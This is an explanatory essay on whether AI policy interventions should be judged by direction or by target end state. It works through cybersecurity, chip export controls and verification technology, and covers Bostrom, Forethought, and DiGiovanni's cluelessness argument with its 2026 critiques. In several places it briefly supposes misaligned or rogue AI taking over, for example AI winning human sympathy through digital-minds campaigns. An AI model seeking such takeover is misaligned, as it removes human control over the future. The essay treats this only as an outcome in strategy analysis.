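# Choosing AI strategy interventions by direction or by end state

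## Direction and end state: two ways of judging an intervention

People who fund, draft or campaign for AI policy have to decide which interventions to back. An intervention is a deliberate act meant to change how AI development goes, such as a law, a grant, a campaign or a research programme. People can judge one in two broad ways. Directional reasoning means judging whether the intervention makes things better or worse than they would otherwise be. It doesn't require a description of where the world ought to end up. End-state reasoning means first describing that outcome, the target world, and then judging whether the intervention makes it more likely.

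Often the answers coincide. A funder with enough money for only one of three proposals can see how they come apart.

One proposal would improve cybersecurity at AI developers to make it harder for criminals and foreign intelligence services to steal trained models. Another would tighten US export controls on advanced AI chips sold to China, in order to widen the American lead. The third would pay for verification technology, equipment that monitors data centres so that countries that agree to limit AI development can check on one another. No finished version exists. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that getting it ready would take one to two years, and says he has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

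If a funder asks the directional question, whether the world is better with an intervention than without it, cybersecurity does well, since it is hard to think of many situations in which easier theft of powerful models would help. Export controls also do fairly well, at least for a funder who thinks a large lead encourages caution. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) guessed that the project that builds the first successful AI should ideally be many years ahead of the next one, so that it can slow down near the end and add safety measures. He was talking about a company or a team, and applying his point to a country requires a further argument because American companies also race one another. Verification technology ranks last, because the equipment would go unused without an agreement to verify.

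If the same funder's target is a world in which the United States and China hold each other to a limit on AI development, verification technology moves to the top, because governments that distrust each other are unlikely to sign a limit they cannot check. Cybersecurity still helps, since a stolen model could end up with someone outside the agreement. Export controls become hard to rank, because they might either harm the negotiations or help them. Alexander reports the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China has a reason to want an enforced tie if it is losing the race. If the target is instead a world in which the United States reaches powerful AI well ahead of everyone else and sets the terms, export controls go to the top and verification technology drops back to the bottom.

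The same sensitivity appears in real AI strategy work. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. It judges that better developer cybersecurity is desirable under almost all of them, but that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under those that try to preserve an international balance of power.

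### Baselines, target variables and the two tests

Both questions compare the intervention with a baseline, which is what would happen without it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines the baseline as the decision-maker simply wasting the time or money they control. The baseline is therefore different from today's world. If attackers improve faster than defenders, a security grant might leave developers more exposed in two years than they are now and still count as an improvement, because they would be even more exposed without it. If a government would have paid for the same work anyway, the grant changes very little, however good the resulting security.

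Hardly anyone can assess the whole world with and without a grant, so in practice people reason about a target variable, the feature of the world that the intervention's backers want to raise or lower. For the three proposals, it might be the difficulty of stealing a model, the size of the American lead, and the ability of one country to check another's compliance. Bostrom calls useful variables of this kind signposts, and he sets two requirements for them that are hard to meet together. A signpost must be visible from afar, meaning that one can tell whether a given act raises or lowers it, and there must be strong reason to be sure whether more of it is good or bad. The number of people in a room meets only the first requirement, because it is easy to count but we don't know whether a fuller room is better. Expected value meets only the second. More of it is better by definition, but knowing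 this doesn't help anyone choose between two grants.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Write s for the state of the world and V(s) for how good that state is. The intervention leads to a state s₁, the baseline to a state s₀. The directional test is the sign of

V(s₁) − V(s₀).

A positive sign counts in favour of the intervention and a negative sign counts against it. Since nobody knows exactly which state will follow, each V is in practice an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely they are. For the end-state test, let T be the target set: all the states that would count as having arrived. The test is the change in the probability of reaching T,

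P(T | intervention) − P(T | baseline).

T is a set rather than a single point because no description fixes every detail. For example, many possible worlds fit the description "a limit that both the United States and China can verify".

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains a diagram that fits this notation well. It places humanity in a space with three axes: technology, coordination and insight (roughly, understanding of how to use our capabilities). Far out along all three is a region that is safe for anyone who reaches it, which corresponds to T. Dangerous regions lie in between. Bostrom points out that although humanity ultimately needs more of all three, an increase in any one of them is not necessarily good. A civilisation that acquires certain technologies before it can coordinate might enter a dangerous region while moving towards the goal on the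 technology axis.

The diagram also shows when the two tests must agree on an intervention's sign. First, value must rise all the way to the target, so that a step is an improvement exactly when it leads towards T. Second, no step may close off later ones, so that no improvement puts T out of reach. Under those conditions, someone who always chooses improvements reaches T without ever having described it. But the tests may still rank interventions differently. Cybersecurity and verification technology may each pass both tests, and a funder with one grant to give still has to know which does more.

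The directional test counts against a step that lowers value before raising it again, even when the end-state test favours that step. It can also favour an improvement that the end-state test counts against because it closes off later steps. For instance, tighter chip controls might give the United States a real margin of safety but also end any prospect of a joint limit.

The two tests can also disagree because of how someone has defined T. This involves two concepts, existential risk and lock-in. Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or will survive but permanently lose most of its prospects for a good future. Human extinction would count, and so would a permanent global totalitarian regime. Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution, becomes very hard to reverse.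 A lock-in may be good or bad, and mild or severe, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This is an end-state test with a very wide T. *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges it with a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone on Earth with bioweapons, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century drops from 1% to 0%. But the new government also locks in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which makes future civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

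The same paper supplies a formula for the sum. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the intervention. The total change in expected value is then

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The right-hand term is the change in how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. If the baseline value K₀ is 100 and, for simplicity, we leave out all other risks, the world government contributes (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 through survival and 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5 through lower quality, for a total of −4. It passes the end-state test because it raises the probability of T by one percentage point, but it fails the directional test because the total is negative.

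The problem comes from a T that counts every future in which humanity survives as equally good, so it doesn't show that end-state reasoning as such has failed. If T contains only futures in which humanity survives and keeps its present freedoms, the world government fails both tests. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and he has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful where likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, which they do not in the world-government case.

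V can go wrong too, and Bostrom's comparison with chess explains how. An ideal player would calculate every line of play to the end of the game and then choose the best first move. There are far too many lines to do this, so a chess program calculates perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores the resulting position with a simple evaluation function, which gives points for pieces, mobility, control of the centre and king safety. A funder's V(s) is an evaluation function of this sort. A perfect V would account for every later consequence of being in s, including the chance of reaching any T worth having, but a real one scores s on features that people can see.

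### Why the question is pressing for AI

In *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, describes many of the world's biggest companies as racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Some of these companies have begun to ask for the race to be slowed. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes. By 1 December, Anthropic too wanted frontier development to keep pace with safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

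*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a proposal by OpenAI that is almost purely directional. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal gives a rule for taking steps but leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It does not fix the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

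This news changes the funder's baseline. If some kind of limit is now more likely anyway, somebody will have to check that laboratories and countries respect it, so verification technology is less likely to sit unused. It might comfortably pass the directional test even if the funder has no particular end state in mind.

Mistakes matter more when they can't be reversed. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the development of artificial general intelligence as a likely moment of lock-in, particularly if humanity hands over control to AI, willingly or not. Further lock-ins could follow, such as over the legal rights of digital beings or the ownership of resources in space. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than humanity going extinct or losing power to AI. This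 means that people alive this century would settle roughly a third of what is still undecided about how well the future goes. The figure is a personal judgement, and MacAskill says he is not confident that the events behind it will occur. Even if the true figure were much smaller, it would be unwise to count on correcting errors afterwards.

People also disagree about facts and values. Delaney and colleagues trace much of the difference between their nine visions to empirical questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how far it will upset the balance of power between states. But even two people with identical forecasts can differ over how much risk to accept to cure diseases a decade sooner, or over whether one country's dominance would be reassuring or disastrous.

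### The short case for each side

Judging an intervention by its direction requires less knowledge than judging it by its end state. A funder can see that stolen models are bad in 2027 without knowing what a good world in 2100 looks like. It also requires less agreement, which is why people with otherwise incompatible visions can support cybersecurity. History gives some reason for this modesty. MacAskill, who does not himself favour a purely piecemeal approach, observes that generation after generation felt sure of what a perfect society would look like and was wrong in ways their descendants found obvious.

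The chess comparison also shows a weakness in this approach, however. Evaluation functions in chess work because masters have played enough games to learn which features of a position tend to lead to a win. Nobody has yet been through a transition to superintelligence, so a funder's confidence that a wider lead or slower progress is a good sign rests only on argument and analogy.

The main argument for having a target is that it helps set priorities. MacAskill expects many huge problems to arrive at once during the transition, and solving whichever looks most urgent gives no guidance on the largest choices, such as whether society should speed AI up to cure disease and create abundance, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Alexander says more bluntly that to regulate AI or react to it, "you need to know what you're aiming for". The funder has the same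 problem on a small scale. If all three proposals would improve the world, the directional test favors all of them and doesn't show which should get the only grant.

A defender of directional reasoning can reply that the funder should simply choose the biggest improvement. That is correct as far as it goes, but the funder then has to compare fewer thefts, a longer lead and a better chance of a treaty, and the value of each depends a good deal on what happens next. Verification technology, for example, is worth a great deal if a treaty follows but almost nothing otherwise. To work out these values, the funder has to describe something close to a set of end states.

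Aiming for a particular end state is risky because people may choose a bad one and reach it. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. He argues that even if everyone could agree on the wish, humanity might still choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismally flawed. MacAskill accepts much of this worry, so he recommends aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could still steer towards a very good future without having already decided what that future is.

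## Finding out which way an intervention pushes

The directional test gives an intervention a plus or minus sign, but a funder can rarely tell which just by reading the proposal. To find the sign, the funder names the target variable, works out whether moving it in the chosen direction would be good, checks whether the intervention moves it that way, and then looks for anything else the intervention changes.

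The cybersecurity proposal's target variable is the difficulty of theft. Raising it is very probably good, although someone who fears that one company or country will pull far ahead might see theft as a crude way to narrow the gap. A grant for stricter access controls probably does make theft harder, unless staff find the controls so tiresome that they bypass them. The last step, checking for side effects, is the easiest to skip, and a funder who measures only the difficulty of theft will miss them. Strict security takes up engineers' time, may slow safety research along with other work, and may keep outside evaluators away from the models.

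In a short November 2025 note, *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, Anthony DiGiovanni sorts these questions under two headings and credits the scheme to Anni Leskelä. Outcome robustness means that moving the target variable in the chosen direction would be good on balance, even given deep uncertainty about the long-term future. Implementation robustness means that the intervention moves the variable as intended and doesn't move other variables in ways that might outweigh the benefit. Here, the case for an intervention is "robust" if it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, especially undiscovered ways it could backfire. A funder can have a robust case that a grant will do some good while being very unsure how much.

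DiGiovanni's example of a failure of outcome robustness concerns who settles space. He thinks it is unclear whether humans would be better than misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), though most people would assume so. Both categories are very broad, and their members could differ in many ways, some favoring humans and others favoring AI. His example of a failure of implementation robustness is AI safety work, which might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk it was supposed to lower. Or it might lower that risk but make another route to extinction more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the first example, the second doesn't depend on speculation about the far future, since complacency in companies is already familiar.

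DiGiovanni warns that people often establish one kind of robustness and forget the other, or show only that an intervention moves its target. For example, someone who has shown that chip controls widen the American lead still has to show that a wider lead is good and that the controls don't do greater damage elsewhere.

### A sign calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose the intervention moves the target variable as intended with probability 0.7, moves it the wrong way with probability 0.2, and does nothing with probability 0.1. Moving the variable in the intended direction is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. For simplicity, assume that every movement does either one unit of good or one unit of harm. Assume also that the two uncertainties are independent, so the funder would learn nothing about whether the target was a good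 one by finding out whether the intervention works.

The average movement in the intended direction is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and a full movement is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units on average. The expected effect through the target variable is therefore

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 units.

If the intervention's other effects do more than 0.30 units of expected harm, the sign reverses.

This intervention does good through the target variable 60% of the time, including the lucky cases in which it pushes a badly chosen variable the wrong way, and does harm 30% of the time. That margin is small enough that side effects worth about a third of one successful movement would cancel the benefit. Better execution can't make up for a doubtful target. If moving the variable is as likely to be bad as good, the target's factor of 0.6 becomes 0, and even a flawless intervention achieves nothing on average.

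The result also depends on the two simplifications. If harmful movements do twice as much harm as helpful ones do good, the expected effect falls from 0.30 to 0.60 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. Dropping independence can reduce it nearly as much. If all the original probabilities stay the same but the intervention always moves the variable when moving it would be bad, it does good with probability 0.5 and harm with probability 0.4, so the expected effect falls to 0.10. Chip controls might behave like this if they widen the American lead most reliably when a wide lead provokes a dangerous response.

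### Disagreement among specialists in 2021

In AI strategy, people have found it hardest to estimate the probability that moving the variable is good at all. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, described this problem in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He judged grants by their effects on the very long-term future. He had spent hundreds of hours talking with experienced people in the field about possible intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single intervention. He found very little consensus on which of these goals were even net positive. His colleagues disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and about how such a catastrophe would most probably happen. He thought there might be less agreement than a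 few years earlier, perhaps partly because more people had joined the debate.

Muehlhauser was describing the field before ChatGPT, and researchers have since surveyed specialists about intermediate goals more systematically. He said Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough good grants because it could not pay people to pursue a goal without knowing whether the goal would help. It backed a few goals that it had come to think were clearly worthwhile, including certain lines of research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their designers want). Much of its other funding went to research, training and building up the field.

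Disagreement doesn't prove that a sign is unknowable. Muehlhauser noted that his organisation did not need a consensus before spending large sums, but he thought the disagreement in this case reflected a real lack of clarity. If a funder deferred to a field that was evenly split over slower progress, they would have to put the probability that slower progress is good near one half. By the calculation above, the change in pace from even a perfectly executed slowdown would then be worth roughly nothing, leaving aside the slowdown's effects on who leads and what they build.

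### Simple and complex cluelessness

Those specialists had good arguments both for and against slower progress. In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why this is worse than simply not knowing what will happen.

Every act has countless effects that nobody can foresee. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This can change which children those people conceive, and therefore everything those children and their descendants do. Greaves denies that such effects fade with time or cancel out. When many independent effects of similar size add up, some good and some bad, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of their number. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman leads to a better history than not helping her.

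But she thinks this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, doesn't matter for decisions. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching, equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. These effects cancel in expectation, even though they won't in fact, so the decision can rest on the foreseeable good of getting the woman across the road.

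Complex cluelessness has no such remedy. It arises when there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them up. Greaves's example is a donation to a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. There is good data on how many children's lives the charity saves. But saving them also changes the size of the population, and the effects of that on everyone else could well be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, but they concern different mechanisms, so they don't pair off like the stories about the dictator.

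Export controls fit the same description. A lead may give more time for caution, but pursuing it may harm cooperation. These two arguments aren't symmetric, so there is no reason to give them equal weight and no obvious way to find the right weights.

Greaves explores, without endorsing, the idea that people in this position should have imprecise credences. Instead of assigning each possibility a single probability, they would hold a set of probability functions, including all those that the evidence supports equally well. The maximality rule, a permissive rule for acting on such a set, allows any act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* uses this rule to argue that many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning, are in tension with assumptions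 about acting under deep uncertainty that seem reasonable.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni went much further in a series of essays from 2025. He concluded that people currently have no justification for preferring any act over any other from an impartial point of view, which counts everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time. If he is right, the sign test fails for every intervention, at least when the funder wants to know its total consequences.

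The argument starts from what he calls unawareness. People can describe some possible outcomes only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous range of worlds, and no one can say precisely how good or bad the whole range is. Other outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Unawareness differs from the ordinary uncertainty of a gambler who doesn't know how a die will land but can list every result and what it pays. A funder of AI policy can't list every outcome, and doesn't know how good or bad many of the listed ones would be.

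DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises. The first is that preferring one act to another is justified only if there is reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give that act the higher expected value; looking better by some rule of thumb is not enough. The second is that someone whose picture of the consequences is too coarse has no reason to expect the idealised verdict to favour either act, which makes the two acts incomparable. The third is that people's picture of the total consequences is that coarse for any pair of acts.

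In the earlier sum, suppose the funder has no good reason to choose any particular probability between 0.4 and 0.8 that moving the variable is good. The intervention's expected value is then imprecise, ranging from 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.10 to 0.30. Whether the intervention beats doing nothing depends on which reasonable probability the funder uses.

DiGiovanni objects to acting on the midpoint of the range because it is one more arbitrary number. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argues that the arguments for always having determinate beliefs are weak. He also doesn't think the value is zero. If two acts were exactly equal in value, a small bonus for one would make it the better choice. Here, a bonus of 0.01 only shifts the range to between −0.09 and 0.31, which still includes both negative and positive values.

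DiGiovanni uses the example of research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. On one set of guesses, the research lowers the probability of a future run by rogue AI by two percentage points and raises the probability of one run by benevolent humans by one point, with the rest spread over other outcomes. If a rogue-AI future is worth 0.7 units and a benevolent human one 2.0, the total effect is +0.0058. If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because those humans reflect less well on what matters, the effect is −0.0122. DiGiovanni admits that these are wild guesses, but he objects that nobody has a principled way to choose between them.

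The argument depends mostly on the third premise. He argues that people can trust their intuitions where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. Neither condition holds for total consequences, which depend on things like the behaviour of superintelligence and of civilisation after it spreads into space. In the record that does exist, new considerations have reversed earlier conclusions. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in July 2026, he suggested campaigns against eating beef as perhaps the clearest example. They looked plainly good for animals until people noticed that those who give up beef may eat smaller animals instead, and that the same amount of meat takes many more of them.

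### Six attempts to escape it

DiGiovanni considers six strategies that people have proposed for coping with an unknowable future, and rejects them all.

The simplest approach is to assume symmetry, treating the unknown consequences as cancelling out because nobody knows which way they point. MacAskill has defended a version of this for effects such as changing who is born centuries from now, and it resembles what Greaves says about the old woman. DiGiovanni replies that the symmetry breaks as soon as somebody makes a discovery. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds realises that such campaigns could help a misaligned AI win human sympathy and take over. This ought to change the campaigner's view of the considerations still undiscovered, but it is unclear by how much or even in which direction. The campaigner then has reasons on both sides but can't weigh them, which is different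 from having reasons that balance.

A more modest idea is to extrapolate from the considerations people know about, as a pollster extrapolates from a sample. But people come across considerations because they find them interesting or because their friends talk about them, which may bias the sample in ways nobody can measure. Not knowing the direction of the bias isn't evidence that the sample is representative.

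Meta-extrapolation means looking to the past for strategies that worked well even though the people using them were ignorant of a great deal. An altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen the modern world but would have done well to promote peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom. DiGiovanni grants that this is some evidence. But those strategies succeeded over two centuries on one planet, where familiar social and economic forces acted on human beings. He doubts that the same forces will determine outcomes on a cosmic scale.

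Others trust simple heuristics because an argument with few steps has fewer places to go wrong. He accepts that any one long chain of effects is less likely than a short one. But there may be a great many long chains, and unless they average out, they could matter more in total than the few short ones people can see.

The fifth strategy is to focus on lock-ins that may come soon, since these should be easier to influence and judge than a long chain of consequences. DiGiovanni considers this one of the best candidates, at least in theory, but objects that it fails both robustness tests, because categories like "humans keep control" are too coarse to evaluate and no one has experience shaping a superintelligence's values.

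That leaves capacity-building, which means giving wiser and better-informed successors more resources and influence, and letting them decide. Muehlhauser recommended something similar in 2021, advising people to build credibility for a future period of crucial decisions. DiGiovanni says this option faces a form of the same difficulty, because "influence for our values" is itself a coarse target variable. He notes that an American victory in the AI race might strengthen liberal democratic values and still do more harm than good by making misaligned AI more likely. Even quietly saving money has side effects, since others may copy the saver and neglect something urgent.

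### Replies from 2026

In August, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) gathered objections to the argument on the main discussion site for effective altruists. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the associated competition drew 76 essays, but the judges did not award a special prize of up to $50,000 because the entries had not significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, who made the argument, and two other specialists, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, so their decision does not show that the objections fail.

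*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes a question that someone hasn't yet answered from one on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated, and objects that saying a question is of the second kind is an extremely strong claim. DiGiovanni takes a little softer position in *AMA*, where he said that people are clueless mostly because they lack the relevant theory. He thinks they could develop it in principle, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, although the bar seems to him very high. That possibility does little to help a funder who has to choose a grant this year.

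The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that people can't model all the consequences of everyday decisions either, yet nobody thinks them clueless about what to do. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. Acts become incomparable once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing detail, and ordinary decisions don't reach that point. This seems a fair reply, but it also means the argument covers fewer decisions. Keeping a model away from a criminal gang for the next two years is close to an ordinary decision, unlike making the next million years go better. A good deal of AI policy lies in between, such as avoiding a war between the United States and China this decade. For policies like that, a funder who cares mainly about people now alive can reasonably ask for a judgment on whether an intervention does more good than harm.

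Ben West disputes the historical evidence. In the same question-and-answer session, he observed that people were discussing both the beef problem and the danger of drawing attention to powerful AI many years ago, so those who went wrong had misjudged a known risk. He also thinks that new considerations have become rarer since about 2016. DiGiovanni responded that many of these people were only coarsely aware of the risk, because they had not grasped the specific ways it could come about. West has the stronger argument. If every misjudged risk counts as a case of coarse awareness, then any history of ordinary mistakes will support the third premise, and it is hard to see what record could count against it. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) suggests treating unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, which people can estimate and put bounds on. That works best where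 they already have the relevant facts but have not yet worked out the implications.

In his first-prize paper, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise expected values but argues that they still rule out some acts. Suppose there are two reasonable views of chip controls. On the first, strict controls are worth +10 and no controls −10, and on the second the values are reversed. A leaky half-measure is worth −1 on both. Tossing a coin to choose between strict controls and none has an expected value of 0 on either view, so it beats the half-measure whichever view is right. An impartial funder therefore has at least one justified preference, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion as he stated it.

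Turning this into practical advice is harder. Thornley proposed a test for spotting acts like the half-measure, but a comment below the essay concedes that the test doesn't work. A judge quoted in *Results* added that an act being best on one reasonable view is only a weak reason to do it. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view and terrible on another, which would favor leaving to campaign for a pause.

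Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects to the maximality rule because it is all or nothing. If a thousand probability functions favour an intervention and one doesn't, the rule yields no preference. He would replace it with degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing an act whose range is −0.10 to 0.30 with doing nothing, valued at exactly 0, gives 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5. A score above 1 would mean that every probability function favours the same act. One of the judges worried that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, which matters in this example because if the lower end is really −0.30, the midpoint falls to 0 and the preference disappears.

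The proposal with the largest practical consequences is bracketing, which means acting only on the effects one can weigh. Another second-prize essay, written under the pen name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version. In this version, one asks whether the act is better or worse for each person, drops everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up what remains. A cybersecurity grant would then get credit for the people it visibly protects, while verification technology would get less because its benefits depend on a treaty. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts bracketing should arguably put near-term causes first.

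His objection is that the results depend on how people group the effects. One funder might be confident that a grant prevents thefts and clueless about everything else. Another could just as reasonably be confident that the grant makes it somewhat more likely that one company pulls ahead and abuses its position, and clueless about everything else. The two funders bracket different effects and reach opposite conclusions. Grouping by person avoids some of this arbitrariness, and one judge became more sympathetic to it, but doubted that it would guide action, because a donation to fight malaria also seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

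*A case for ignoring unawareness* starts from a purely pragmatic reply that if the argument is right, nobody has a reason to choose one act over another, so they may as well assume it is wrong. But the argument concerns only impartial reasons. Honesty and compassion would still count, and they should carry more weight if impartial reasons can't guide the decision. What a person does after rejecting the argument also depends on which premise they reject. Someone who rejects the first because bracketing seems good enough will probably turn to near-term problems, while someone who rejects the second and trusts their best guess should look for as many strange considerations as possible.

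### Whether a described target helps

The end-state test needs both kinds of robustness too. The target set T must be good, and the intervention must make T more likely without also making something terrible more likely. So the difficulty of telling whether a step is good in general is not by itself an argument for end-state reasoning, even if it is easier to tell whether the step leads to a particular outcome.

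In an example from DiGiovanni, an intervention moves ten percentage points of probability from a future run by rogue AI to one run by benevolent humans, and one further point from the rogue-AI future to one run by malevolent humans. Everyone agrees that benevolent humans are best, rogue AI is worse, and malevolent humans are worst. If T is the benevolent future, the intervention easily passes the end-state test. But suppose the benevolent future is only 0.1 units better than the rogue-AI one, while the malevolent future is 2 units worse. The gain is 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the loss is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the intervention does harm on balance. To tell whether an intervention helps or harms, the funder needs to know roughly how far apart the futures are in value, as well as their order.

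Describing T in more detail makes it easier to judge whether T is worth having, but harder to judge whether an intervention makes it more likely. If T is any limit that the United States and China can verify, it is fairly easy to argue that verification technology makes T more likely. But T then includes worlds in which the two governments use the limit to entrench themselves permanently. A funder could narrow T to a verified limit that lapses once safety methods have caught up, between governments that their citizens can remove from office. This version is much more clearly worth having, but it is much harder to say whether a grant for monitoring equipment in 2026 brings it closer.

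## Testing a direction on people with different values

The sign calculations above used a single V, one funder's view of what makes a world better. But a law or treaty usually needs support from some people with other views. So even a funder who is sure an intervention does good by their own standards may want to know whether people who disagree with them about equality, liberty or future generations also have reason to want it.

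Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer a way to test a direction without settling whose values are right. They circulated a first version in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change each person's existing view, whatever it is, rather than arguing for one ethical standard or assuming several in turn and working out what follows from each. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are value positions, and each arrow shows which way someone who starts there should move.

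Let X be the emphasis that a person thinks states should give to some goal today, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances the person should give the goal an emphasis of

f_Y(X).

If f_Y(X) = X + 1, then free-marketeers and egalitarians should both care about equality one unit more than they do now. The function can also be more complicated. If some dimensions of inequality stopped mattering and others became more important, people should change how they think about equality as well as how much they care about it.

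The method varies people's values while holding the facts fixed, so checking an intervention against different forecasts is a separate task. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence arrives this century, that cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, and that economic growth speeds up enormously.

They state two limits. First, f must show some pattern. If the reaction to Y were different for every ideology, f would be just a lookup table with a separate entry for each, and analysts would have to go back to examining standards one at a time. Second, a recommendation must remain acceptable when everyone follows it. Suppose Y gives each of two countries more reason than usual to harm the other. That is a regular pattern, but nobody would accept a general recommendation to attack each other more.

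Chip controls have trouble meeting this last condition. Two governments can't both widen their lead over each other, and if both try, they may only speed up the race. Cybersecurity and verification technology do better, since every developer can protect its own models and every country can check the others. Export controls could still be right for the United States, but their supporters can't present "widen your lead" as something every country has reason to want.

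### What superintelligence would change

Bostrom and colleagues derive a list of desiderata, desirable features of policy that deserve more weight if superintelligence is coming. They group these under four headings and don't claim the list is complete.

**Efficiency** concerns the total benefit to be had. Superintelligence could greatly and quickly raise the limits on wealth, health and lifespan, which makes it more important not to waste the opportunity, so the first desideratum is *expeditious progress*. Superintelligence could also destroy humanity, so another is *AI safety*, meaning both better safety techniques and conditions that encourage developers to use them. *Non-turbulence* is desirable because change could come too fast for institutions that take years to reach agreement.

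The most contentious item is *conditional stabilisation*, the idea that someone should be able to take drastic measures in time if a failure of coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. For example, new technology might make it cheap to build a weapon that kills everyone, or developers might drop their precautions in a race. The measures could include intensive global surveillance, suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a single authority at the top of the world order. Restricting them to such emergencies makes the idea easier to accept, but a government has to build much of the apparatus before it knows whether it will face one. Someone who fears tyranny more than accidents may reasonably want less of this capacity as AI improves.

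**Allocation** concerns who gets what. Everybody would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Anyone who gives weight to fairness should therefore want everybody, including her, to share in the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues call this *universal benefit*.

Superintelligence could also concentrate wealth and power, for example by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines, or transfer them to different people. Nobody knows for certain who will build it, or where, so people who dislike large gambles with their wealth and freedom have reason to want *continuity*, including safety nets that they agree on before they know who has won. People who are badly off now may not want this, because a random exchange of positions would benefit them on average. Bostrom and colleagues answer that those who favour redistribution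 for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality and would not be content for a few of the poor to swap places with the rich.

The remaining circumstance is abundance. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay every human $40,000 a year. At the 2018 population, this would require world output 50 to 75 times that of 2017, or about six doublings. Many goals that now compete for money would then cost almost nothing. A state that rich could transform the lives of the world's poor with 0.1% of its income, so whether it gave anything at all would matter more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They therefore propose as a desideratum a guaranteed minimum of generosity towards many different values, which they call *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

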